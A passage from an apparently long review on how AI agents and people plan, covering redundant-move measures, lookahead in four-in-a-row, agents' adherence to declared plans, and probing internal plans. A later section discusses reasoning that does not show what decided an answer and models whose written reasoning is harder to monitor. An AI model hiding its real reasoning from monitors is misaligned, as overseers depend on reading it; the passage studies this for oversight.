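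The study shows that people wrote better first queries than any of the agents, and that agents' longer searches failed more often. The best agents were doing guided search, but less efficiently than people. Neither step counts nor the Kuiper statistic can show whether these agents also planned several queries ahead.

### Moves that no sensible searcher would make

Comparing an agent with people shows that it wasted effort, but not which steps were wasted. Another approach is to compare the agent's steps with the fewest that would have been enough. *Sophrosyne* (2026) did this for agents that answer questions from databases, comparing the number of times an agent inspected a table's structure with the number of tables in the correct query. Agents made up to 65% more inspections than necessary, and setting the models to reason harder made almost no difference. But an agent has to inspect some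 tables to determine which ones it needs, so part of this excess is ordinary exploration.

*LAMB* (2026) avoids this use of hindsight by judging each action by what the agent could have known beforehand. It counts an action as redundant only if the action reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and prepares no later step. Looking in a drawer that turns out to be empty is not redundant, but looking again is. Simple counts are easier to apply. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) classes a run as looping if the agent repeats one action five times in a row, or issues the same query three times on a shopping site. However, these thresholds are arbitrary, and they would also class agent B as looping if it repeated its training run with several random seeds to check the result.

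Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, built a task in which software can identify these errors from the agent's moves alone. The agent moves around a grid and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold tasks, and the agent can complete some of these only after others. It has to complete a final task within a limited number of moves. The tasks have random names such as "9J7T", so the model can't use what it learned in training to guess their locations or order.

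Before each move, the software lists the worthwhile destinations. These are the unvisited cells next to visited ones and the known tasks that are ready to complete. If the final task is ready, it is the only destination. A move that brings the agent no closer to any destination is an error. This rule isn't enough by itself, because an agent between two destinations could walk back and forth forever and always be approaching one of them. The software therefore also keeps a "stale score" for the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

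$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of separate loops the agent has walked, $e_t$ counts the third and later uses of each connection between two cells, and $n_t$ counts the third and later visits to each cell. When there are several destinations, a move that raises $S_t$ is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor it has already explored, goes up one cell, returns, goes down one cell and returns. It is now in the middle cell for the third time, so $n_t$ rises from 0 to 1 and the last move is an error. Going into a side passage and coming back once would not have been an error. The allowance of two comes from the mathematics of exploring networks, where a searcher can cover everything without using any connection more than twice.

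The software records an exploration error if the agent could make progress only by entering new cells, and an exploitation error if it could do so only by completing known tasks. If both were possible, the error counts as both. Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences in exploration errors (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in the models' success, and differences in exploitation errors for less than 1%. The first figure is partly to be expected, since no agent can finish without first finding the tasks.

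Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but they took different routes in the second half of a run. Gemini kept entering new cells on its way to known tasks, while Claude stayed on cells it had already visited, even when an equally short route led through new ones. Neither habit counts as an error under this measure, which is designed not to favor one reasonable strategy over another.

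The most useful experiment for an overseer was about memory. Park and colleagues gave the agent a summary at each turn of the cells visited, the cells still open and the tasks ready to complete. All of this information was already in the conversation.

| Model | Summary | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
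| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 |

Exploration errors fell by more than four fifths in both models. Most of the redundant moves evidently came from losing track of what had already happened, which a change to the scaffold can fix, rather than from an inability to plan. Karim and Keon used the same logic in their simulated laboratory, where three models repeated too many measurements. They gave the models a ledger of past results, a note on how the landscape was built, or a list of promising new candidates. Each aid addressed one possible cause, so it should reduce the repeats only if that cause was at work.

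The grid measure would be hard to apply directly to research because it relies on the distance between cells, and nobody can calculate how far an agent is from an unknown document or a better learning rate. Repeating a measurement is also useful when results are noisy, whereas looking at the same cell twice never is. An overseer could still flag the clearest cases of needless repetition, such as an agent sending an identical query to an unchanged collection when the earlier results are still in its context.

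A trace without such errors isn't evidence of planning either. A short script that always moved to the nearest destination, without checking what lay beyond it, would make few or no redundant moves on Park and colleagues' maps. Agent A's grid of 100 settings has no redundant runs because no combination occurs twice.

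## How far ahead people and language models look in a board game

A searcher's moves alone rarely show whether it looked past the next step, so the first researchers to study lookahead closely asked people to think aloud. Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play*, turned one chess player's words into a diagram of the moves the player had considered. Later researchers inferred lookahead from people's moves alone, and others have now read it from the written reasoning of language models. Researchers have applied both newer methods to the same simple board game, so people and models can be compared, though not easily.

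### Drawing a search from spoken words

The player, a member of a college chess club, took almost 17 minutes to choose a move in a middle-game position and talked throughout, at about 115 words a minute. Newell and Simon had to decide whether each remark described the board or proposed a move. They treated a remark that the enemy queen threatened a pawn as description, and a remark that a bishop could take a knight, followed by the likely reply, as the start of a line of play.

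Together, the lines made a tree of 64 positions, or about four new positions a minute. Since a tree doesn't show the order of the search, Newell and Simon drew a second diagram, in which each line of play runs from left to right and each return to an earlier position starts a new row below. Such diagrams became known as problem behaviour graphs.

The graph showed, as the tree had not, that the player usually followed a single line with little or no branching, then went back to the position on the board and started again. The 23 starts included only eight different first moves, because the player kept returning to the same few and following them further. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had collected similar records, called this progressive deepening. Neither depth-first nor breadth-first search would produce this pattern. One advantage is that a person has to remember only one position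 at a time, plus a summary of how good each first move seemed.

Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, describes the full method that Newell and Simon developed. The researcher works out which concepts and moves the person is using, traces the person's path in a problem behaviour graph, and looks for rules that would explain each choice. The researcher then writes the rules as a program that must reproduce the path. Around 1971, Waterman and Newell tried to automate transcript analysis with a program called PAS-I. But Newell and Simon's method offered no systematic way to combine results from many people, and according to Ohlsson nobody draws problem behaviour graphs any more.

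People may also consider positions that they don't mention, although Newell and Simon thought the true number could be at most double their count. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious problem in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, which is that de Groot's think-aloud records showed no difference between stronger and weaker players. The stronger players did remember positions better. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether experts look further ahead or recognise more patterns.

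### Inferring lookahead from moves

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied how far ahead people plan in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a game that was new to their players. In this game, four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a line wins. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions, so nobody can search them all.

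The researchers wrote a program that imitates a person choosing a move. It starts with a heuristic value function, which is a quick estimate of who stands better. The function gives credit for pieces near the centre and counts four patterns: connected pairs, unconnected pairs, threes and fours. Leaving out random error, it is

$$V(s) = V_{\text{centre}}(s) + \sum_i w_i\left(c_{\text{own}}\,n_i^{\text{own}} - c_{\text{opp}}\,n_i^{\text{opp}}\right)$$

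where $n_i$ is the number of patterns of type $i$ that each side has and $w_i$ is that pattern's weight. The factor $c$ equals a constant $C$ for the player whose turn it is and 1 for the other. It is there because a three wins at once on its owner's turn, while on the other player's turn it can still be blocked.

Suppose a three has a weight of 5, a connected pair has a weight of 1, and $C = 2$. Player A has a three, and player B has a three and a pair. Ignoring the centre, the position is worth $2 \times 5 - 6 = 4$ to A on A's turn and $5 - 2 \times 6 = -7$ to A on B's turn.

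The program then grows a tree by extending the line that currently looks best. In one example, Black has two candidate moves with values of 2.3 and 1.8. The program extends the first and finds a reply for White that lowers its value to 0.3, so it extends the second next. It also prunes, dropping any move whose value falls too far below the best alternative. After each extension, it stops with a fixed probability. To make human-like mistakes, it adds random error to its estimates and overlooks some patterns.

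Ten numbers control the program, including the weights, the pruning threshold and the stopping probability. The researchers looked for the values that made the program's choices most like a particular person's. Because the program is random, no simple formula gives its probability of making a certain move, so they estimated it by running the program on the same position until it made the person's move. A likely move tends to turn up after fewer tries. They then measured planning depth as the length of the sequence in the program's tree in which both sides play their best moves, counting each player's move as one step.

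When van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the program to part of a person's games, it predicted 40.8% of the moves in the rest. Versions without a tree did worse. Data not used in the fitting also gave the program some support. The squares it searched resembled those that people looked at (average correlation 0.54 across ten people), and its search trees helped predict how long people took to move.

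Thirty people then played over five sessions, and their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. The researchers attribute about 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version. When players had 20 seconds per move instead of five, they planned more deeply but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

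The estimated depth was four to six moves, which is more than players reported. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that the later moves are much vaguer than the first few. Their program often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, whereas people tend to stop. Adding a rule for stopping early lowered the estimates, but depth still rose with expertise, so the rise is better established than the figure of four to six. The researchers think experts may search more deeply because they recognise patterns faster, so the rise doesn't settle the old argument about chess.

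People don't always look this far ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play unfamiliar board games once each. They compared the players' 9,892 moves with the predictions of two programs. One looked only at the position after its own next move and scored it by how far the move advanced its own goal and blocked the opponent's. The other searched about five moves ahead and used a more refined value function. The one-step program gave the moves people made a probability about 1.7 times as high, on average (geometric mean), as the deeper-searching program did.

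The one-step program did less well with tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and with games in which completing a line loses. Towards the end of a game, when fewer moves remained, deeper search predicted people's moves about as well as the one-step program did. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found similar flexibility in puzzles where people collect gems. For each group of puzzles, the program that best matched people's first plans looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required, so shallow search is not a sign of poor planning when the task needs nothing deeper.

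### Reading trees from written reasoning

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study of language models playing four-in-a-row. They entered 27 models in a tournament in which every pair played four games, 1,404 in total. At each turn, a model received the board as a line of text, reasoned in writing and gave a move. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning. The results about search trees therefore apply only to the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete traces. Most of these 14 models, such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, date from 2025.

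GPT-5, which also played in the tournament, acted as a judge and turned each complete trace into a tree. If a model wrote that it could play in the centre or the corner, and that the opponent might answer the centre move on either side, the tree would have two first moves, with two replies under the centre move. The judge had the same difficulty as Newell and Simon because a trace mentions many squares just to describe the board. A simple program that collected every square mentioned found 18.1 per trace, while a person reading the same traces marked only 6.3 moves per trace as under consideration.

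On 140 traces that a person had also transcribed, the judge's trees scored 0.956 for similarity to the person's, where 1 means identical. The judge got the greatest depth right in 98.6% of the traces, so errors in reading them are unlikely to explain the main results.

The deepest line in a language model's trace averaged 1.78 moves, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. The typical model therefore looked ahead less than two moves (its own and one reply). The estimate for people is four to six moves, but it measures the best line in the tree, which can't be longer than the deepest one. This difference in definition makes the gap between people and models look smaller. However, the program used for the human estimate tends to search for too long, which makes the gap look larger, so its size is uncertain.

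Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, though the extra reasoning may have helped it read the board as well as consider more moves. Chen and colleagues then used a regression to separate the effect of depth from that of breadth, the number of first moves considered. Models with greater breadth won more when depth was held constant (coefficient 0.075, $p = 0.0025$), but depth had no detectable effect after controlling for breadth (coefficient −0.015, $p = 0.82$). The regression could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth, because there were so few models and depth and breadth tended to rise together.

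### How the same tree can lead to different moves

A model may write down a long line of play and then choose a move as if it had looked only one move ahead. To detect this, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a move from a tree. Suppose a model considers two moves, "attack" and "defend", and two replies to each. A value function like the one above scores each position, and higher scores are better for the model.

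| First move | Score after it | Opponent's reply | Score after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 | Plays elsewhere | 9 |
| Attack | 4 | Blocks and makes two threats | −6 |
| Defend | 1 | Plays on the left | 0 |
| Defend | 1 | Plays on the right | 2 |

The myopic rule uses only the second column. Attack scores 4 and defend scores 1, so the model attacks.

The full-tree rule assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the model. Attack is then worth −6, the lower of 9 and −6, and defend is worth 0, the lower of 0 and 2, so the model defends. In a deeper tree, the same calculation starts at the end of each line and works back, taking the highest value where the model moves and the lowest where the opponent does.

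A third rule mixes the two. If $\gamma$ is the weight given to what comes later, the value of a first move that leads to position $s$ is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\min_{s'} V(s')$$

where $h(s)$ is the score straight after the move and $s'$ stands for the positions after each reply. Attack is worth $4 - 10\gamma$ and defend $1 - \gamma$, so the model defends once $\gamma$ exceeds one third. With $\gamma = 0$ this is the myopic rule, and with $\gamma = 1$ the full-tree rule.

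Chen and colleagues allowed for some randomness by giving each move a probability proportional to $e^{V}$. In the example, the myopic rule gives attack a probability of 95%, and the full-tree rule gives it about 0.2%. If the model attacks, that turn is strong evidence for the myopic rule. The researchers fitted the pattern weights separately for each rule, then added up this evidence over all usable turns.

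### Which rule the models followed

The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable turns. Only the myopic rule predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 turns where only the full-tree rule did. In the mixed rule, the best value of $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a program that searched a tree predicted people's moves better than one that didn't.

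The trees still helped to predict a model's choice, because they showed which first moves it had considered. They helped most for models that considered only a few, since those models' choices depended mostly on which moves they thought of.

The value function came from research on people and might be inaccurate for positions further ahead, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general set of patterns. The myopic rule again fitted every model better, but the best $\gamma$ was no longer zero for three of them. For GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting it was 0.44, which would be high enough to make the model defend in the example above. Some of the models may therefore have made some use of deeper lines.

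The researchers also checked whether their method could recognise a player that used the full tree. They simulated moves under each rule, using the models' real trees, and fitted both rules to the simulated moves. For 12 of the 13 models, the method identified the correct rule whichever rule had generated the moves. The exception was Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the fewest turns.

The trees were also very uneven, which these checks don't correct. The 140 traces transcribed by a person contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so most first moves had no reply. The full-tree rule therefore compares some moves scored after the opponent's best reply with others scored before any reply. If the model in the example had written no replies to attack, that move would have kept its score of 4. Following the rule on such a tree would often mean rejecting a move because the model had examined it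 more carefully. A sensible player wouldn't do that, so part of the rule's poor fit may come from gaps in the trees.

A model that follows this myopic rule still plans one step ahead, because it predicts the position after its own move and chooses accordingly. The value function adds some foresight. An opponent's three is dangerous only because of what the opponent can do next, and a model can recognise that danger without writing out the next move. The models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats won more often.

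### Removing paragraphs from the reasoning

A tree can fit a move well even if the written reasoning didn't produce the move. Chen and colleagues tested directly whether the reasoning mattered by editing the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role, the first move it discussed and how far ahead it went. The researchers then deleted certain paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model as if it were the model's own reasoning, and had the model give a move without reasoning further.

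They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, because otherwise the model could have repeated it. Removing only these paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of cases. The table shows how often each of the three models changed its move when the reasoning about one first move was also removed.

| What the researchers did | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of another move |
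|---|---|---|
| Removed the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Put back paragraphs about the first move only | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also put back deeper paragraphs | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The first row shows that the written reasoning affected which move the models chose. Removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice, while removing a discussion of another move almost never did. But the models still made the same move in 40% to 68% of cases with the whole discussion of it removed, so they could often find it from the board and the rest of the trace.

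Restoring the paragraphs about the first move brought back most of the original choices. Restoring the paragraphs about deeper moves then lowered the share of choices that differed from the original by at most 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper lines had a negligible effect on the choice.

Those lines could still have mattered in a way the experiment didn't rule out. Suppose a model follows a line for four moves, finds that it wins, and then writes in a separate paragraph that the first move looks strong. The researchers would have put that paragraph back because it names only the first move, so the model could rely on the verdict without the analysis behind it. A stricter test would delete the deeper paragraphs and everything written after them, then let the model continue reasoning from there. If it reached the same verdict, the deeper analysis probably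 hadn't mattered.

The model comparison makes this explanation less likely, because verdicts based on deeper lines should have made the full-tree rule fit better. But the trees were uneven, which weakens this argument. Together, the two experiments give good evidence that these models relied mainly on short lookahead in this game, and weaker evidence that their longer lines had no effect.

### When a short view is sensible

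If a model's predictions get worse the further ahead it looks, it may do better to ignore the distant ones. A model with a 10% chance of losing track of the board at each further move would have the position right 90% of the time after one move, but only 66% after four. The full-tree rule can add to the error because it takes the lowest of several uncertain scores, which tends to be the one with the most unfavourable error. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to rely less on distant predictions.

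They also offer less flattering explanations. A language model may be bad at carrying values back through a tree when the relevant sentences are scattered over a long text. It may also have learned to look for obvious threats instead of comparing lines. An overseer could help tell these explanations apart by supplying the correct position after each reply. If the model then began to use deeper lines, it had probably ignored them before because its predictions were unreliable. If it still ignored them, the problem would more likely be how it combines what it has written.

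None of this explains why the models write lines that they don't use. The researchers point out that thinking takes people time and effort, so they have a reason to stop when it no longer affects the decision. Models may have had little such pressure in training.

A more basic weakness of the comparison with people is that the human trees are inferred from moves, while the models' trees come from text, which may leave out part of what the network computes. A fairer comparison would fit the program used for people to the models' moves as well, or have people think aloud while playing four-in-a-row and give their transcripts to the same judge. All the evidence also comes from one small game with fixed rules and an opponent. A research agent has no opponent choosing the worst outcome for it, and it can run an experiment to check an uncertain prediction.

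### Short-sighted choices in another task

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reached a related conclusion using a task with no opponent. Agents answered questions by following links between facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent goes from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. The software gave the agents a set of facts that was guaranteed to contain a route to the answer.

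The researchers compared three ways of choosing a link, all using the same model (by default Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024). A greedy agent took the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search kept several of the highest-scoring partial routes. A lookahead agent simulated further steps before each choice. As questions required more links, the greedy agent's accuracy fell quickly, beam search helped only a little, and the lookahead agent's accuracy fell more slowly.

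The first choice of link accounted for much of the difference. The greedy and beam-search agents often began with a link that scored well but led to a poor region. All three agents did about equally well when forced to start with a correct link, and all three failed when forced to start with a misleading one.

Wang and colleagues also prove that keeping more routes can't solve the problem in general. Suppose beam search keeps the three highest-scoring routes, and the first step of the only successful route has the fourth-highest score. The search discards that route before any later reward can reveal its value. A similar example exists for any fixed number of routes, provided there are enough alternatives.

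This seems to conflict with four-in-a-row, where winning was associated with considering more first moves but not with looking further ahead. The likely reason is that strong moves in four-in-a-row often look strong immediately, because they make or block a visible threat, so a player who considers enough moves will probably notice one. In the tasks Wang and colleagues constructed for their proofs, the best first step looks worse than the alternatives, so considering more options helps little unless something other than the immediate score determines which ones are kept.

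The paper's title overstates what the experiments show. Wang and colleagues define reasoning as choosing each step by its immediate score, so their proofs apply to any agent that works this way, whether or not it is a language model. They don't prove that a model that reasons freely in writing must work this way, which has to be tested with experiments like those of Chen and colleagues. In one of the proofs, the lookahead agent also has access to the real rewards, while the agent it is compared with has only a score that may be misleading.

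An overseer could set a similar trap for a research agent with the earlier choice between a new learning rate, which helps at once, and a larger network, which helps more but only after a second change. The budget would have to be too small to try both, and the agent would need enough information to predict the later gain. If the agent repeatedly chose the larger network in such tasks, but chose the learning rate when the overseer removed the later gain, this would show that it was considering the second change. The scaffold would have to leave the choice to the model, because otherwise the scaffold might be doing the lookahead. Wang and colleagues also built software that does this, and with it Llama 3.1 8B often outperformed GPT-4o reasoning step by step.

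## Declared plans and plans held inside the network

The language models that played four-in-a-row often wrote out lines of play that hardly affected their moves, so the plan an agent writes may not be the plan it acts on. An agent can have a declared plan in its notes, an executed plan in its actions, and an internal plan in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes.

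An agent can declare a plan, act in a way that matches it, or represent it inside its network without doing either of the other two. If agent A had written B's notes about overfitting and then launched its grid anyway, it would have declared B's plan without executing it. If A's script had happened to begin with dropout at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, its first three runs would have been the same as B's, so its actions would have matched B's plan even though A had neither written that plan nor represented it. And if B's session had crashed just after B read the log, B's network might already have represented the dropout test, but neither its notes nor its actions would have shown this.

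### What agents do after declaring a plan

In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared declared plans with executed ones. Their agents chose among four patterns:

- Predefined: the agent writes the whole plan before it acts and doesn't revise it.
- Sequential: the agent carries out one step at a time and revises the rest as results come in.
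- Hierarchical: the agent divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers, which are further calls to the model.
- Search: the agent writes several plans, carries out each one independently, and has a judge pick the best result.

The search pattern is closer to repeated attempts than to planning, because the agent tries every candidate in the world before it chooses.

The researchers then ran each model in three conditions. With no plan, the agent worked in a ReAct loop, a common scaffold in which the model reasons briefly, takes one action and reads the result. With an unenforced plan, the agent chose a pattern and wrote a plan, which the researchers added to the prompt of the same loop. With an enforced plan, software passed the task to a program that was built for the chosen pattern and controlled the order of the work.

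The researchers tested whether agents followed their unenforced plans by using software to match each declared step to the agent's actions. A run passed only if it included every checkable step in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions in between. The table shows the share of runs that passed. ALFWorld contains household tasks described in text, Mind2Web and WebArena contain tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified contains software problems.

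| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents followed long plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because missing one step means failing the whole plan. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. For two of the three models, the drop on ALFWorld was much steeper.

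These percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs often disagreed about whether the agent had followed its plan (Cohen's kappa was 0.35), and the software's agreement with each of them was about the same (0.31 and 0.34). Leaving a plan can also be sensible, such as when the agent plans to fetch a mug from the cupboard but finds it on the table.

Enforcing the plan improved results, but some of the largest gain may have come from repeated attempts. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 48% of tasks with an unenforced plan and on 92% with the search pattern enforced. But the search program carried out about three plans for each task. Three independent attempts, each with a 48% chance of success, would succeed on $1-0.52^3$, or 86%, of tasks if the judge always recognised a success and all tasks were equally hard. The programs that carried out a single plan are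 a fairer comparison, and they succeeded on 56% of tasks with the predefined pattern, 63% with the sequential one and 84% with the hierarchical one. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved 38% of problems with no plan, 36% with an unenforced plan and 44% with the best enforced pattern.

An overseer who sees an agent work through its plan step by step should therefore check whether the scaffold was dispatching the steps. The quality of the written plan is also a poor predictor of success. A language model that graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 gave DeepSeek's unenforced plans 2.84 on average and its search plans 2.53, although the search plans succeeded almost twice as often. Within each pattern, the correlation between a plan's grade and its success never exceeded 0.18. The agents were also poor at choosing a pattern. On WebArena, DeepSeek succeeded on 46% of tasks when it chose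 the pattern itself and on 58% when the researchers imposed the search pattern every time.

### Plans built on assumptions

An agent often has to abandon a plan because it relied on a wrong guess. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) compared two ways of dealing with missing information. An aggressive agent guesses whatever it can't see, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when an action fails. A conservative agent plans only as far as the observed facts allow.

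In one task, the agent had to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B solved similar numbers of these problems whether the agent was conservative or aggressive. The conservative agents made far fewer failed attempts but usually needed more calls to the model. The difference in calls was modest until the researchers gave the aggressive agents accurate statistics about the buildings, for example that one room was directly east of another 86% of the time. The aggressive agents then needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones.

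In some versions, the model wrote a formal description of the building, and a conventional planning program used it to calculate the route. Aggressive agents tended to enter likely connections as certain. A route that relies on five connections, each 86% likely and independent of the others, will be correct only 47% of the time. Huang and colleagues warn that this could do harm if the statistics were wrong, but they didn't test the agents with false statistics.

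The researchers set each agent's style through its prompt, so the same model wrote long or short plans depending on its instructions. The length of a declared plan is therefore poor evidence of foresight. It is more useful to check which steps rely on something the agent has observed. B suspected overfitting because of what it saw in the log, and it assumed that dropout would help but tested that assumption at once. A ten-step plan that took the benefit of dropout for granted would have looked more farsighted but rested on weaker evidence.

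### Whether written reasoning shows what determined the answer

A model can answer correctly and still give a wrong account of how it reached the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

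The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence it, because the model reads its own text as it continues. However, the four-in-a-row models often made the same move after researchers had deleted the relevant part of their reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that overseers monitor written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warn that this will miss some cases and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

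Newer models give more cause for this worry. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The post also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If B had been such a model, it might have compared several remedies for overfitting without mentioning any of them.

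An overseer without access to the network can test a declared plan by editing it. For example, the overseer could change the cause given in B's note to a network that is too small, then let B continue from there. If B still chose dropout, the note probably hadn't determined its choice. But B might also have chosen dropout because it noticed that the edited note contradicted the log, so the overseer would need to read what B wrote next.

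### How to look for an internal plan

To look for a plan in the activations, researchers usually start with a probe, a simple program that learns to predict something from them. They record the activations at one moment in many runs, along with what the agent did later. If $g$ is the list of activations, a linear probe gives each possible later action $k$ the score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and predicts the action with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights $w_k$ until the predictions are as accurate as possible, and the researchers then test the probe on new runs.

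Suppose a probe could predict, from B's activations just after it read the log, that B would try dropout. B might already have represented the test, but the activations also contain what B had just read, including the widening gap between training and validation error. If B usually responds to such a gap with dropout, a probe that detected only the gap would predict dropout just as well. Researchers guard against this by training a second probe on the agent's input alone and checking whether it does worse. Even if it does, the result isn't conclusive, because a network may process its input into a form that is easier for a probe to use without representing any later action.

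Even if the network does represent a later action, it may not use that representation to choose. Researchers therefore change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match. One way is to add the probe's weights for a different action:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

If $w_k$ stands for "increase the network's size", B should now do that instead of trying dropout. Any large disturbance could change what an agent does, so the researchers also need to add random numbers of about the same overall size and compare the effects.

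### A network that plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied these steps to a small network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network, which was not a language model, had learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without being given a planning procedure or a separate model of the game.

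Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The researchers trained probes to predict from a square's 32 numbers which direction the player would next step onto it from, and which direction the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes did far better than probes that saw only the board.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the predictions improved during the wait, as one would expect if the network was using the time to plan.

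For the final test, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so when the researchers added random numbers instead.

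| Layer changed | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random numbers sometimes diverted the player too, so the comparison is necessary, but the probe weights worked much more often. The network still had to find its way along the other route, even if marking squares "never" simply acts like a wall across the short one. In the published examples, the arrows changed to show the new route before the player had followed it.

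This is good evidence that the network represents later moves and uses them to choose the next one. The evidence that it also evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from selected examples in which a better route replaced a bad one. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one word fragment at a time, so it could in principle reach the end of a line of verse before choosing a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses the rhyme first. They built an approximate copy of parts of the network instead of training a probe for each future word. The copy is made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as a particular word or sound. The researchers used the copy to form hypotheses, which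 they tested by changing the original model's activations.

In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote different words in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". Intervening at the line break also made the model end on an unrelated word, "green", but the same change elsewhere had no effect. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

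The model was therefore using a word it had not yet written to choose the words before it. This is lookahead over a single line, and the experiment doesn't show that the model compared possible endings by how good a line each would make. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or their tools may have missed the plan. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes.

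### Staying and switching inside a language model

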